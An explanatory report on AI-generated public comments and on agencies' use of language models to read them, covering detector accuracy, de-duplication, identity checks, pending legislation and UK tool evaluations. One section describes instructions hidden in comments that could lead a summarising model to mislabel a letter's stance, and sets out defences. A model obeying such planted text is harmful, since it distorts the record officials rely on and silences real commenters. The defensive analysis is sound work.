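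The researchers also tested versions of the same manuscripts that professional human editors had corrected. Editing cut one detector's rate of false flags from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The author and the content had not changed, so those detectors were partly responding to how polished the writing was.

The leading commercial products do much better. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on a set of texts written entirely by recent models. GPTZero also flagged almost none of the pre-ChatGPT application essays in Isley and colleagues' data. But even with no errors on 200 human texts, the true false-positive rate could still be about 1.5%, and none of those texts was a comment on a regulation.

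The two products also disagree more about AI text than about human text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second group AI. An agency that used GPTZero instead of Pangram could therefore measure a share of AI comments about a fifth lower in the same docket.

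A more basic problem is that detectors can flag human writing that AI has only lightly edited. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), researchers had a model make small improvements to research abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals, but after the edits Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. On that evidence, a flag on the farmer's letter may mean only that she had her grammar fixed. When the researchers used software designed to disguise AI text, both detectors missed nearly all of it. A campaign that wants to hide its use of AI can use such software, which an honest commenter has no reason to do.

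### Why a good detector can still be wrong half the time

According to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written. Even an accurate detector could screen out many human comments by mistake, because human comments may greatly outnumber AI ones.

If 5% of the comments in a docket of 100,000 were AI-generated, a detector that catches 95% of AI comments and wrongly flags 1% of human ones would flag 4,750 of the 5,000 AI comments and 950 of the 95,000 human ones. One in six of its 5,700 flags would be wrong. If only 1% of the comments were AI-generated, a detector with the same error rates would catch 950 of them but flag 990 human comments, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

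| AI-generated share of 100,000 comments | AI comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 51% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 950 | 17% |
| 30% | 28,500 | 700 | 2% |

People publish about 1.5 million comments a year on Regulations.gov, by Marcum and Paine's count. If nearly all of them are written by humans, a detector with a 1% error rate would wrongly flag roughly 15,000 a year. Pangram classed two of the FCC's 144 filings as fully AI-generated, and the same error rate would produce one or two false flags among that many filings. Both may well be AI-generated, but the count alone isn't enough evidence of that.

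A detector that is too unreliable to judge individual comments can still give a fair estimate for a whole docket, because its expected errors can be subtracted. With the rates above, the true share is the flagged share minus 1%, divided by 94%, so a docket with 5.7% of its comments flagged has a true share of 5%. The same reasoning suggests that detector errors don't fully account for Originality.ai's result. Even if its tool wrongly flagged one human comment in ten and caught 95% of the AI ones, about 24% of the 707 comments would be AI-written. The correction works only if someone has measured the error rates on similar comments. Rates measured on news articles or student essays may not apply.

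### Whose comments get flagged by mistake

A detector's error rate can also be much higher for some writers than its average suggests. People writing in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, which makes a perplexity detector more likely to flag their work as AI-generated. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers. An agency that filtered its docket with such a tool would wrongly discard comments from immigrants more often than comments from native speakers.

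That result is old, and the bias seems to depend on the detector, the language and the length of the text. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero made more mistakes on international applicants' essays. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that Czech essays by non-native writers were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the English pattern. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported that its product was significantly biased against non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

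Most companies that make AI detectors advise against using them on very short texts, and many public comments are very short. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) collected comments from federal dockets related to AI and set aside those under two pages. The form letters among them had a median length of 113 words. Detectors are therefore weakest on the kind of comment that mass campaigns produce.

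### Easier writing and a weaker signal

The case for letting people use AI is that commenting has long favoured those who can pay for expertise. *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) tested whether a language model reduces that advantage by asking people to write mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a model's help and some without. Reviewers then rated the comments' quality.

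People at every level of education found the writing easier with the model, and reviewers consistently rated the assisted comments higher. But participants who used the model did not report understanding the policy any better. Arsenault and Kreps note in their summary of the work that education remained the strongest predictor of understanding.

The model did not help less-educated people more than others, so the gap in quality stayed about the same. Arsenault and Kreps argue that the improvement may still matter most to less-educated people, because it could make a comment good enough for officials to take seriously. That is plausible for a farmer who knows about the ice but writes badly, but less so for someone with no particular knowledge of the proposal, because an agency needs a fact or an argument, and the reviewers only scored mock comments without deciding which ones required a reply.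 Spangher and colleagues found that models writing comments unaided tend to produce general criticism with little first-hand experience.

Because AI makes writing easier, a well-written comment also reveals less about its author. A careful two-page comment used to show that someone had spent an evening on it and probably knew the subject. Isley and colleagues describe the same loss in admissions, where essays improved much more in grammar, style and clarity than in substance after ChatGPT arrived. Admissions officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers controlled for quality. If agency staff react the same way, suspicion could offset some of the benefit of using a chatbot to polish a comment.

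For an agency, the weaker signal mostly means more work, because staff can no longer use polish to decide which letters to read closely. A legislator loses more, because the effort behind a constituent's letter was evidence of how much that person cared about the bill.

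## How can a comment system resist manipulation?

Detectors can't reliably tell an agency who or what wrote a short comment, so the more useful defences work whether a person or a machine wrote it. Officials can check the sender, combine copies into one entry, make organisers name their funders, punish people who use others' names, and limit what comment-reading software can do. Each defence leaves gaps. Some also put off honest commenters more than dishonest ones, because a paid campaign, unlike a farmer, has staff to handle the extra steps.

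### Checking the sender

The lightest check is a CAPTCHA, a test on a web form, often a small picture puzzle, that tries only to distinguish human visitors from programs. Regulations.gov has one, and in 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advised agencies with their own comment sites to consider adding one. By Marcum and Paine's count, 129 federal agencies do not take part in Regulations.gov, and several agencies, including the FCC, run separate systems, so a fix to the main site does not cover them.

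A CAPTCHA would have slowed a simple program like the one Weiss used in 2019. It doesn't stop a person from pasting in machine-written text, and AI agents are now good enough at filling in web forms that the test is losing its value. It also doesn't verify the name on the comment, so anyone typing in the stolen names from the net neutrality docket by hand would have passed.

A confirmation email is a more direct check against impersonation. The system emails the address on the comment to ask whether the owner of that address sent the comment. This catches an impersonator who gives the named person's real address, but not one who gives an address they control themselves.

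The agency also has to decide how to treat a comment when the supposed sender doesn't reply to a confirmation message. If it holds each comment until the sender clicks a link, it will lose real comments from people who miss the message. When Southern California's air district contacted 172 supposed senders, only five replied. People who have just submitted a comment would surely respond more often, but many still would not. If the agency instead posts the comment and sends a link for "I did not send this", it loses no real comments, but it misses every impersonation where the victim overlooks the message.

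The strictest option is to make commenters log in with an account linked to a government identity document. That would stop most impersonation and make it hard to invent commenters, but a campaign could still pay real people to sign.

### Anonymity against authenticity

Supporters of stronger checks can point to ACUS, which noted that false attribution harms the people whose names are taken and can deceive the agency, especially when the supposed author claims first-hand knowledge. Nina Mendelson, a senior fellow of the Conference, argued in a statement attached to the recommendation that identity can provide "critical context", and that a comment on how much an accessibility rule matters should carry a different weight if it comes from a wheelchair user.

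The Administrative Procedure Act invites comments from "interested persons" without requiring their names, and Regulations.gov accepts anonymous comments. Some people with important information have good reasons to stay anonymous. A worker on a dairy farm may know that the owner fakes the well tests but fear being fired for saying so. In 2026 the Census Bureau proposed leaving undocumented immigrants out of the population count used to divide seats in Congress, and few of those immigrants would object if they had to log in with a government account.

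Requiring commenters to be named publicly would also invite a constitutional challenge. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. An agency could more easily defend a system that confirmed identities privately and published comments without names, though this would do little to reassure commenters who fear the government itself.

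Much of this dispute goes away if officials decide what to check about a commenter based on how they will use the comment. An argument that the agency has misread its own statute is right or wrong whoever makes it, so the agency gains nothing by checking the author. A claim that wellheads freeze from December to February is evidence, and an agency that wants to rely on it has reason to ask who is speaking and how they know. A city council counting how many residents object needs to know that the senders exist and live in the city. Identity checks therefore make more sense for councils and elected boards than as a requirement for commenting on a federal docket.

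### Grouping near-identical comments

Agencies already use de-duplication software to group form letters. One standard method is MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s to find duplicate web pages. Two short comments are enough to show how it works:

- A: "Monthly testing will cost small farms too much money."
- B: "Monthly testing will cost family farms too much money."

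The software splits each comment into overlapping pairs of words. Each of the two comments yields eight pairs. Six pairs appear in both comments, so there are ten distinct pairs in all. The comments' Jaccard similarity is the number of shared pairs divided by the number of distinct pairs, or 6/10.

Comparing every comment with every other one this way is slow, because a docket of 100,000 comments requires about five billion comparisons. MinHash therefore replaces each comment with a short list of numbers. It shuffles all the word pairs into a random order, records which of each comment's pairs comes first, and then repeats the process with a new shuffle. The table gives each pair's position in three shuffles.

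| Word pair | Found in | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 | Shuffle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| monthly testing | A and B | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| testing will | A and B | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| will cost | A and B | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| cost small | A | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| small farms | A | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| cost family | B | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| family farms | B | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| farms too | A and B | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| too much | A and B | 6 | 2 | 3 |
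| much money | A and B | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In shuffle 1, "farms too" comes first for both comments, so they match. In shuffle 2, A's first pair is "cost small" and B's is "too much", so they differ. In shuffle 3 they match again, on "much money".

Each of the ten pairs is equally likely to come first in a shuffle. The two comments match if that first pair is one of the six they share, but not if it is one of the four that appear in only one comment. The chance of a match is therefore 6/10, which equals their similarity, so the share of shuffles that match is an estimate of the similarity. Three shuffles gave two matches, or 67%. With 128 shuffles, the estimate would typically be off by about four percentage points.

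To avoid checking all five billion pairs, the software can split each list of 128 numbers into 32 blocks of four and compare only comments that share a whole block. Two comments with similarity *s* share at least one block with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁴)³². This probability is about 99% at a similarity of 0.6 and about 0.3% at 0.1, so the software finds nearly all the close copies and skips nearly everything else.

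One changed word lowers the similarity a lot here only because the comments are so short. If someone changes a word in the middle of a 100-word letter, the old and new versions still share 97 of 101 word pairs, a similarity of 96%, so the method works well on form letters that people have lightly personalised.

MinHash fails on a third comment: "Sampling our well every month is more than a dairy this size can afford." This makes the same complaint as A but shares no word pair with it, so their similarity is zero and no setting of the software will match them. A language model can write thousands of such versions, and MinHash would count each as a separate letter.

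### Grouping by claim

Software can group reworded comments by what they assert. A language model restates each comment's claims in a standard form, such as "monthly testing costs small dairies more than they can afford". A second program turns each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups claims with similar numbers. Ten thousand rewordings of the same comment would fall under one claim, and staff would have one argument to answer, with the comments that make it attached.

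Claim grouping can lump together comments that make different points. The farmer's letter about frozen wellheads could end up with the cost complaints under "monthly testing is a burden", and staff would miss its point about the ice. Such a mistake can hide a point that the law requires the agency to answer, whereas a MinHash mistake usually just leaves staff with extra reading. Staff should therefore be able to open every letter in a group, and the software should flag any letter with a fact or number that the group's heading lacks.

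Grouping comments by claim keeps copies from inflating a claim's apparent support, but it does not filter out false evidence. Suppose an opponent of the testing rule has a model invent fifty farmers. One says a monthly test contaminated his well, and another says the only laboratory in her county has a three-month backlog. Because the claims differ, each gets its own heading, beside the real farmer's point about ice. Fifty different inventions now get more attention than fifty thousand copies, so the method gives manipulators a reason to invent varied claims.

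An agency can check the backlog by calling the laboratory, but it can't easily check a private experience, so knowing who sent the comment becomes useful again. Officials could contact the person, ask for a document, or look for independent support before they rely on the story. They couldn't do this for every comment in a large docket, but they need to do it only for the few factual claims that would change the rule.

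### Arguments, counts and labels

Faking large numbers of comments would lose most of its purpose if officials gave no weight to volume. Richard Pierce, another senior fellow, argued in a statement with the ACUS recommendation that mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments all come from the public's mistaken belief that rulemaking is a vote. He wanted the Conference to consider discouraging mass comments, which he thought had "no value" when they only state support or opposition. A third fellow, Randolph May, had filed comments in the net neutrality proceedings and reported that the number of comments often made it nearly impossible to search the docket for useful data.

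Mendelson agreed that rulemaking is not a vote but thought that Pierce's view left too much out. Many statutes require agencies to weigh things that data can't settle, such as the dignity of disabled people or the scenic value of public land, and the Act explicitly lets people submit "views" as well as data. Mendelson proposed treating a large volume of comments as a "yellow flag" that prompts the agency to investigate, for instance by contacting the communities concerned. That seems the better rule for value questions, but it works only if staff first establish that the comments are genuine, because otherwise anyone with a language model could trigger an investigation.

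Labelling letters that belong to an organised campaign is milder than removing them. Labels help readers understand a docket, but readers may take them as a reason to discount the letters. Mendelson objected to such discounting. Regulated companies hire lawyers to write their comments, and officials still treat the views as the companies' own, so people who sign a group's letter deserve the same treatment.

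A "computer-generated" label is hard to apply fairly. If the agency relies on detection software, it will mislabel some comments written by people. If it asks commenters to declare their use of AI, only those who answer honestly will get the label.

Agencies can also post one representative copy of a form letter with a count of the copies received. This makes the docket easier to read, but people whose copies aren't posted can't confirm that the agency received them, and outsiders can't check the count.

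### Naming the payer and punishing impersonation

Funding disclosure is meant to counter astroturfing by real people. Southern California's board members voted without knowing who had paid for 20,000 emails, and a line naming the client would have helped them judge the messages. The Supreme Court already has a similar rule, which requires most outside groups that file a brief in a case to state whether a party's lawyers wrote any of it and whether a party helped pay for it.

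The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 exempts written comments filed in a public proceeding, so it does not require disclosure of who paid for them. Forgers would ignore a rule that did. To be useful, the rule would also have to trace money back to its source, because a company can pay a trade association, which pays a coalition, which hires the platform. It would need a minimum amount so that a parents' group that spent $200 on leaflets would not have to file a report.

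Penalties are the main answer to forgery. It is already a federal crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, but enforcing that law requires finding the culprit and proving intent. New York's investigation took four years to reach its first settlements, and the lead generators' settlement payments came to only about 59 cents per fake comment in the broadband campaign. The attorney general's office recommended stronger laws against deceptive comments and impersonation.

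Two California laws come close to covering the gas-appliance emails but may not apply to them. The state's bot law, as the legislature passed it in 2018, forbids using an automated account to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election, and a board's vote on furnaces is not an election. The state also makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online, but prosecutors must show that the impersonator acted knowingly, without consent, and in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. A platform that believed the supporters on its client's list had consented could dispute that it acted knowingly.

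A better-designed state law would make the organiser keep proof that each person approved the message sent in their name, and hand it over on request. Investigators would no longer have to prove what a company knew, and the cost would fall on the business sending the messages. Honest campaigns would have to keep these records too, but a platform that shows each sender a draft already has most of them.

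### Instructions hidden in a comment

When an agency uses a language model to read its docket, a commenter can manipulate the output through the text of a submission. The model receives the agency's request to summarise a letter and the letter that follows as one run of text, and nothing inside the model firmly separates the two. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a sentence in the letter that looks like an instruction might cause the model to record the wrong stance or overstate the letter's importance. A human reader may not notice the sentence, especially if the formatting hides it.

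Training has made models better at ignoring instructions planted in comments, but an agency should not depend on that alone. It can tell the model to treat everything in a submission as material to analyse and never as a request, and clearly mark where the submission begins and ends. It can also compare the text in the file with what a person sees on the page, and send any mismatch to staff.

Restricting what the model can do matters more, because restrictions still work when the model is fooled. The program that reads comments doesn't need to send email, browse the web or edit the docket. If it reads each letter separately and can return only a stance, a topic and a supporting quotation, an instruction hidden in a letter can do little more than cause that letter to be mislabelled. The risk is greater when a model summarises many letters at once, because an instruction in one could change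 how the model describes the others.

A second check can catch some of the manipulation that gets through. The check could be a different model, a keyword search or an official reading a random sample, and a person would settle any disagreement. The same trick may work on two similar models, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a human.

These safeguards require almost nothing of commenters, so they deter fewer people than identity checks do. But the agency should review a suspicious passage rather than delete it automatically. Someone commenting on a rule about AI security might quote a hidden instruction as an example, and even a manipulative letter can contain an argument that the agency must answer.

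### The ACUS recommendation and its successor

The nonbinding recommendation that ACUS adopted in June 2021 is still the fullest official advice to agencies on these problems. It treats mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments separately because they raise different issues.

For mass comments, ACUS recommended a shared de-duplication tool that agencies could adapt. It also suggested that agencies invite organisers to submit one letter with many signatures. An agency that posts only a sample should explain how it chose what to display, and any total it publishes should include the copies. ACUS advised agencies to flag computer-generated comments or store them separately where feasible, and to note this in the docket.

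The most practical advice concerns comments filed under false names. Agencies should let people whose names appear on comments they did not send ask to have the comments anonymised or removed, even after the deadline. If an agency relies on a comment it knows carries a false name, it should keep an anonymised copy in the docket and acknowledge the problem when it publishes the final rule. This preserves a useful argument without attributing it to someone who did not make it. However, victims have to discover the comments themselves.

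The 2021 text predates ChatGPT and does not cover models that read comments. In April 2026 ACUS began looking for consultants for a project that would. Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) describes the project's scope as how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments, including how they buy and use AI tools and contractors. In October ACUS asked the public for views by December 28, 2026, according to PRIA's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026). The full membership will not meet on the project until December 2027 or June 2028, so agencies will be choosing their tools without ACUS's advice for at least another year.

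### H.R. 9643

Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a narrower proposal, H.R. 9643, in July 2026. His office presented it as a response to AI tools that flood agencies with comments and dilute the views of real people.

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would make agencies verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments where practicable, and could post a single sample with a count. The White House budget office would issue guidance within 240 days, and each agency would adopt a policy on mass and computer-generated comments within a year. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report within two years on how common computer-generated comments are and how to identify them, so agencies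 would have to set their policies a year before that report was due.

The bill defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes primarily from software, so a person's comment would not count just because a chatbot corrected its grammar. But the check at submission applies only to the sender, so a person who files a letter written entirely by AI would pass. The bill does not require anyone to confirm names or disclose funding, and it sets no penalties. It applies only to comments on federal rules, so it would not have covered the emails to California's air boards.

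Its predecessor, H.R. 7528, was nearly identical and had bipartisan support. The House passed it in May 2024, according to The Lobby's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024). That December, a Senate committee under a Democratic chairman sent an amended version to the full Senate, according to FastDemocracy's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024), but the Senate never passed it.

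According to Legis1, the House oversight committee approved an amended version of the new bill by 24 votes to 19 on July 22, 2026, with all voting Republicans in favour and all voting Democrats against. Higgins had said in the committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) that changes to the bill addressed the minority's concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill".

The amended version was probably the one that the committee's chairman, James Comer, offered at that meeting. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), keeps the human check and the labels but drops the permission to post a single sample. As of August, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed the committee vote as the latest action. The bill will lapse, as H.R. 7528 did, unless the House and Senate both pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

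## How do governments use language models to read public comments?

Governments mostly use language models to sort comments by topic and to label each writer's position, work that staff or contractors used to do by hand. British officials have published detailed evaluations of two such tools. The US health department lists at least three in its public inventory, but gives no accuracy figure for any of them.

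### From the letter to the reply

A complete system would have eight steps, though most agencies use software for only some of them. The farmer's point about frozen wellheads could get lost at any step.

The software first copies what people typed into the web form and extracts the words from attachments, using character recognition for scanned pages. Tables of test results may come out scrambled. A photograph may yield no text at all, so staff need to open any file that produces little or none.

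The software then groups near-identical letters, often with a method such as MinHash, and staff read one letter from each group. If the farmer signed a form letter and added a sentence about the ice, staff will miss that sentence unless the software shows how the copies differ.

In the third step, a model splits each letter into separate claims. This can remove important context. For example, if a commenter writes that nobody can draw a sample in certain months, the model can leave out the months. Reviewers should therefore compare some of the claims with the original letters. The two British tools skip this step and label each answer as a whole.

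The fourth step is finding themes, which the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes. The British department built CAT with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. CAT sends batches of responses to Google's Gemini models several times, shuffling the order each time so that a response's position matters less, and then merges overlapping themes. It also looks for "golden insights", points that only a few people raise but that matter for policy. Officials read a random sample of responses and then rename, split, merge, add or delete themes. As with grouping by claim, the mention of the ice could be lost here in a broader theme.

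Next, the model rereads every response and assigns it themes from the approved list, and sometimes a stance. CAT assigns a theme only when most of its models agree. Officials can correct the labels, but the labels can't capture a point that is missing from the list. A stance label also loses detail. For example, neither "support" nor "oppose" fits a farmer who supports testing in summer but opposes it in winter.

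In the last three steps, a model summarises each theme, matches the claims to the provisions they concern, and drafts replies. Staff check the summary against the letters, a lawyer confirms the matches, and policy officials edit the replies. The summary may leave out the months. The model may fail to match the farmer's claim to a provision because the farmer never cited a section number. A reply may answer the summary instead of the letter, or give a reason that the agency never considered.

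### What US agencies disclose

Congress requires federal agencies to keep public inventories of how they use AI. The health department's inventory includes two entries from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). One, *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling*, covers a tool, begun in 2023, that groups similar comments. Staff still review every comment by hand afterwards, according to the entry.

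The other CDC tool labels stance. According to HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, work began in July 2023 with comments on a change to the foreign quarantine rules. The team had already tried software that measures sentiment, but sentiment can differ from stance, as when an angry letter supports a rule. The team chose a generative model because a classifier trained on comments about one rule may not work on the next, where the arguments differ.

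The entry for the stance tool lists it at the "implementation and assessment" stage but gives no implementation date. It lists the documentation of the evaluation data as missing or unavailable. Unlike the entry for the grouping tool, it includes no commitment that staff will read every comment. In August 2026, Bloomberg's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reported that the CDC was using a tool that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral about a rule.

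The third entry, HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*, describes a language model that the Administration for Children and Families used to tag comments by topic, sentiment and intent (such as a question or suggestion) and to write first drafts of summaries. Policy experts chose most of the topics. The agency retired the tool in February 2024. The entry omits the rule's name and the reason for the retirement, and almost every other field reads "N/A".

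*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 health department pilot on comment analysis that relied on people to review the model's output. The pilot may be the same project as the retired tool, but the inventory entry has too little detail to confirm that.

The department rated all three tools as affecting neither rights nor safety. Only two of the nearly 450 AI uses in its latest inventory fall in the category that requires stricter risk management, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. The low rating may be because a comment-sorting tool doesn't decide anyone's benefits, but such a tool can keep an argument from reaching the officials who write the rule.

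Bloomberg reported, based on the Department of Transportation's AI plans, that the department uses agentic AI (software that carries out several steps on its own) to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Staff have fewer chances to catch a mistake when an agent completes more steps before anyone checks its work. ITS JPO's *Categorizing Public Comments for CAFE Rulemakings* describes a project that tested several AI methods on comments about fuel-economy rules. The project's organisers said they did not intend to remove humans from the process.

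The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has explored sorting comments by topic, according to *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes AI in rulemaking. Skerry also describes a 2025 lawsuit to make the Education Department disclose how far it uses AI in rulemaking. The group that sued suspects the department of using AI to review and answer comments.

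Agencies' AI inventories may not show every office that uses a language model to read comments. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report uses of off-the-shelf commercial products collectively instead of listing each one, so an office that pastes its comments into a commercial chatbot might never appear by name.

### Consult's first live test

The UK government has published much more about Consult, a tool built by its Incubator for AI, an in-house technical team. British departments run about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. A consultation is like a US comment period, except that officials usually ask a set of numbered questions.

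Consult's first live use was on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as Botox and lip fillers. The consultation drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The Incubator both built the tool and assessed it.

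Consult proposed themes for each question, and four Scottish officials revised them over several rounds. Consult then assigned themes to every response. Six officials divided the responses among themselves, reviewed the themes it had assigned, and changed any they disagreed with.

The evaluators used an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure agreement. Suppose an official assigns two themes to the farmer's letter, cost and frozen wells, and the tool assigns only cost. The tool's precision, the share of its themes that the official accepts, is 1. Its recall, the share of the official's themes that it found, is 1/2. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 2/3. The evaluators averaged the scores for all responses.

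Consult scored 0.76, and the officials left its labels unchanged on 60% of responses. In an earlier test on a different consultation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 when compared with each other and chose identical themes 62% of the time.

Most of the corrections were for things Consult had missed, with the officials adding themes 1,671 times and removing them 763 times. They marked 793 responses as containing an "other" point outside the list, while Consult used that label 47 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "other", they also removed "no reason given" because they had found a reason that Consult missed.

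Some of those "other" labels were mistakes, or a catch-all for negative responses. The officials later concluded that most of the missing themes had been in Consult's original long list and were lost when they and Consult shortened it. They advised other departments to trust the tool's themes more and edit them less.

Makinson and colleagues give more weight to the themes' ranking, which they see as the main influence on policy. On most questions, correcting the labels moved themes by less than one place on average, though on two questions one theme moved five places. In the example they print, the two most common themes swapped places. Rankings are less useful to a US agency, which may have to answer a point made in a single letter.

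### Higher scores and what they measure

| Consult evaluation | F1, tool against people | F1, people against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81 (a different consultation) |
| Water regulation | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, first round | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, second round | 0.86 | not measured |

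In the largest evaluation, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a 2025 Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) concluded that Consult's labels were closer to the reviewers' labels than the reviewers' labels were to each other.

The way the Incubator ran the test favours Consult, so the result doesn't prove that the tool is as good as a person. Every reviewer started from Consult's labels. When two people separately edit the same draft, each edited copy will usually be closer to the draft than to the other copy. Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged on 73% of responses. If two reviewers each did that independently, both would leave the labels unchanged on only 53% of responses, and they would match on the rest only where they made the same change. The actual match between reviewers was 65%. Officials also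 refined the themes between the round that compared reviewers and the round that tested Consult, which could have raised Consult's score.

The results for campaign responses, which came through an outside website, are more worrying. In the first round, reviewers disagreed heavily with Consult and with each other. In the second round, a single reviewer checked each response, and Consult's score nearly doubled. The Incubator called the results encouraging, but without a second reviewer, they can't show whether the labels had improved or people had simply accepted more of them.

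The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reported that, in the water review, the AI tool Consult agreed with "one or both" of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Those percentages are not comparable, because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

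In the transport department's evaluation, CAT agreed more closely with people who had seen its answers. It scored 0.75 against labels that people chose without seeing its choices, and 0.93 when people corrected its labels. It found 75% of the main themes that people had identified on their own, but 90% of those on lists that officials had made by editing its suggestions. The tests used different responses, and crowdsourced workers helped label some of the material in the blind test, so anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, may not explain the whole gap. The blind scores are still the better guide to what the tool can do alone.

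Even the blind labelling score depended on a good list of themes, which people had written. The Department for Transport cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues in which models had to find the themes as well as assign them. The best F1 score was 0.45, since a model can't assign a theme it never found.

These evaluations are least informative about rare arguments. The ranking test in the disability-benefits evaluation excluded any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question. In a docket of 4,000 letters, that would exclude any theme raised in fewer than 200. Officials kept 92% of CAT's golden insights without major changes, but they had read only a random sample of the responses. If one letter in 4,000 mentions the ice, a sample of 200 has a 5% chance of including it. So although reviewers could reject a rare theme that CAT had made up, they would seldom notice one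 it had missed.

Reviewers changed Consult's labels about as often on responses from people who reported a disability or health condition (27.0%) as on responses from people who did not (27.6%), which is reassuring on one question of fairness.

### Savings so far and savings promised

| Use | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Consult on the water review | 2 hours of processing, £240, and 22 hours of expert checking | Reported from actual use |
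| CAT on four transport exercises | 15,000 hours and £0.5 million saved | Estimated against full manual analysis |
| CAT on all transport consultations | £1.5–4 million saved a year | Projected |
| Consult across government | 75,000 days of work, costing £20 million, saved a year | Projected |

Only the first row gives actual time and cost, and it has no measured time for doing the same job by hand. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses for the review. If 22 hours was the total staff time, the experts spent an average of 1.6 seconds on each response, so they can't have checked them all. Checking every response would have taken about 264 hours at 19 seconds each, the median in the disability-benefits evaluation. The review team did separately read stakeholders' submissions in detail.

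The transport department's estimate compares CAT with a hypothetical in which people rigorously analysed every response. Officials sometimes analyse only a sample of a very large consultation, so the work that CAT replaced might have been cheaper and less thorough than the estimate assumes. Some of the claimed saving therefore reflects broader coverage rather than lower spending.

The projection for all transport consultations assumes the department would use CAT on about 55 a year and bases the cost on a consultation with around 15,000 responses. The 75,000 days is the government's estimate of all the time officials now spend on manual analysis. It is an upper limit on the time saved, because officials would still need time to check the tool's work.

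Checking can take a lot of time. CAT's users spent an average of 160 minutes reviewing themes for every 100 responses they read. The Scottish officials found approving the themes so demanding that Makinson and colleagues judged the process unsustainable for future consultations.

### Reading everything, or checking less

The best argument for these tools is that the manual process also misses things. The transport department's guidance recommends building the list of themes from a sample of 100 to 200 responses. People get tired and disagree about what a response means. CAT processes every response, both to find themes and to assign them. Scottish officials said that Consult made them less likely to project their own expectations onto the responses and left them more time to think about what the findings meant.

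The main objection is that staff may stop engaging with what people wrote. *Ticking the Boxes* (Aida, 2026), published in Notice & Comment, imagines an agency that tells a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A junior official given that order might develop doubts while reading the letters, but a model would probably comply. Even an agency with good intentions has trouble checking summaries for omissions, a problem that Ascher (2026) raises in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. An official can easily check whether a summary describes one letter correctly, but to check that it left out nothing important from thousands of letters, the official may have to read them all, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

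British government bodies are moving towards less checking. The Scottish reviewers said they would prefer not to check every response, but they still wanted some human checks. In May 2025 the UK government announced that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reviewing each response. They would still review the themes and how the tool had sorted responses into them. The transport department made formal checks of CAT's labels optional. Both decisions were based partly on scores from reviewers who had seen the tool's answers first.

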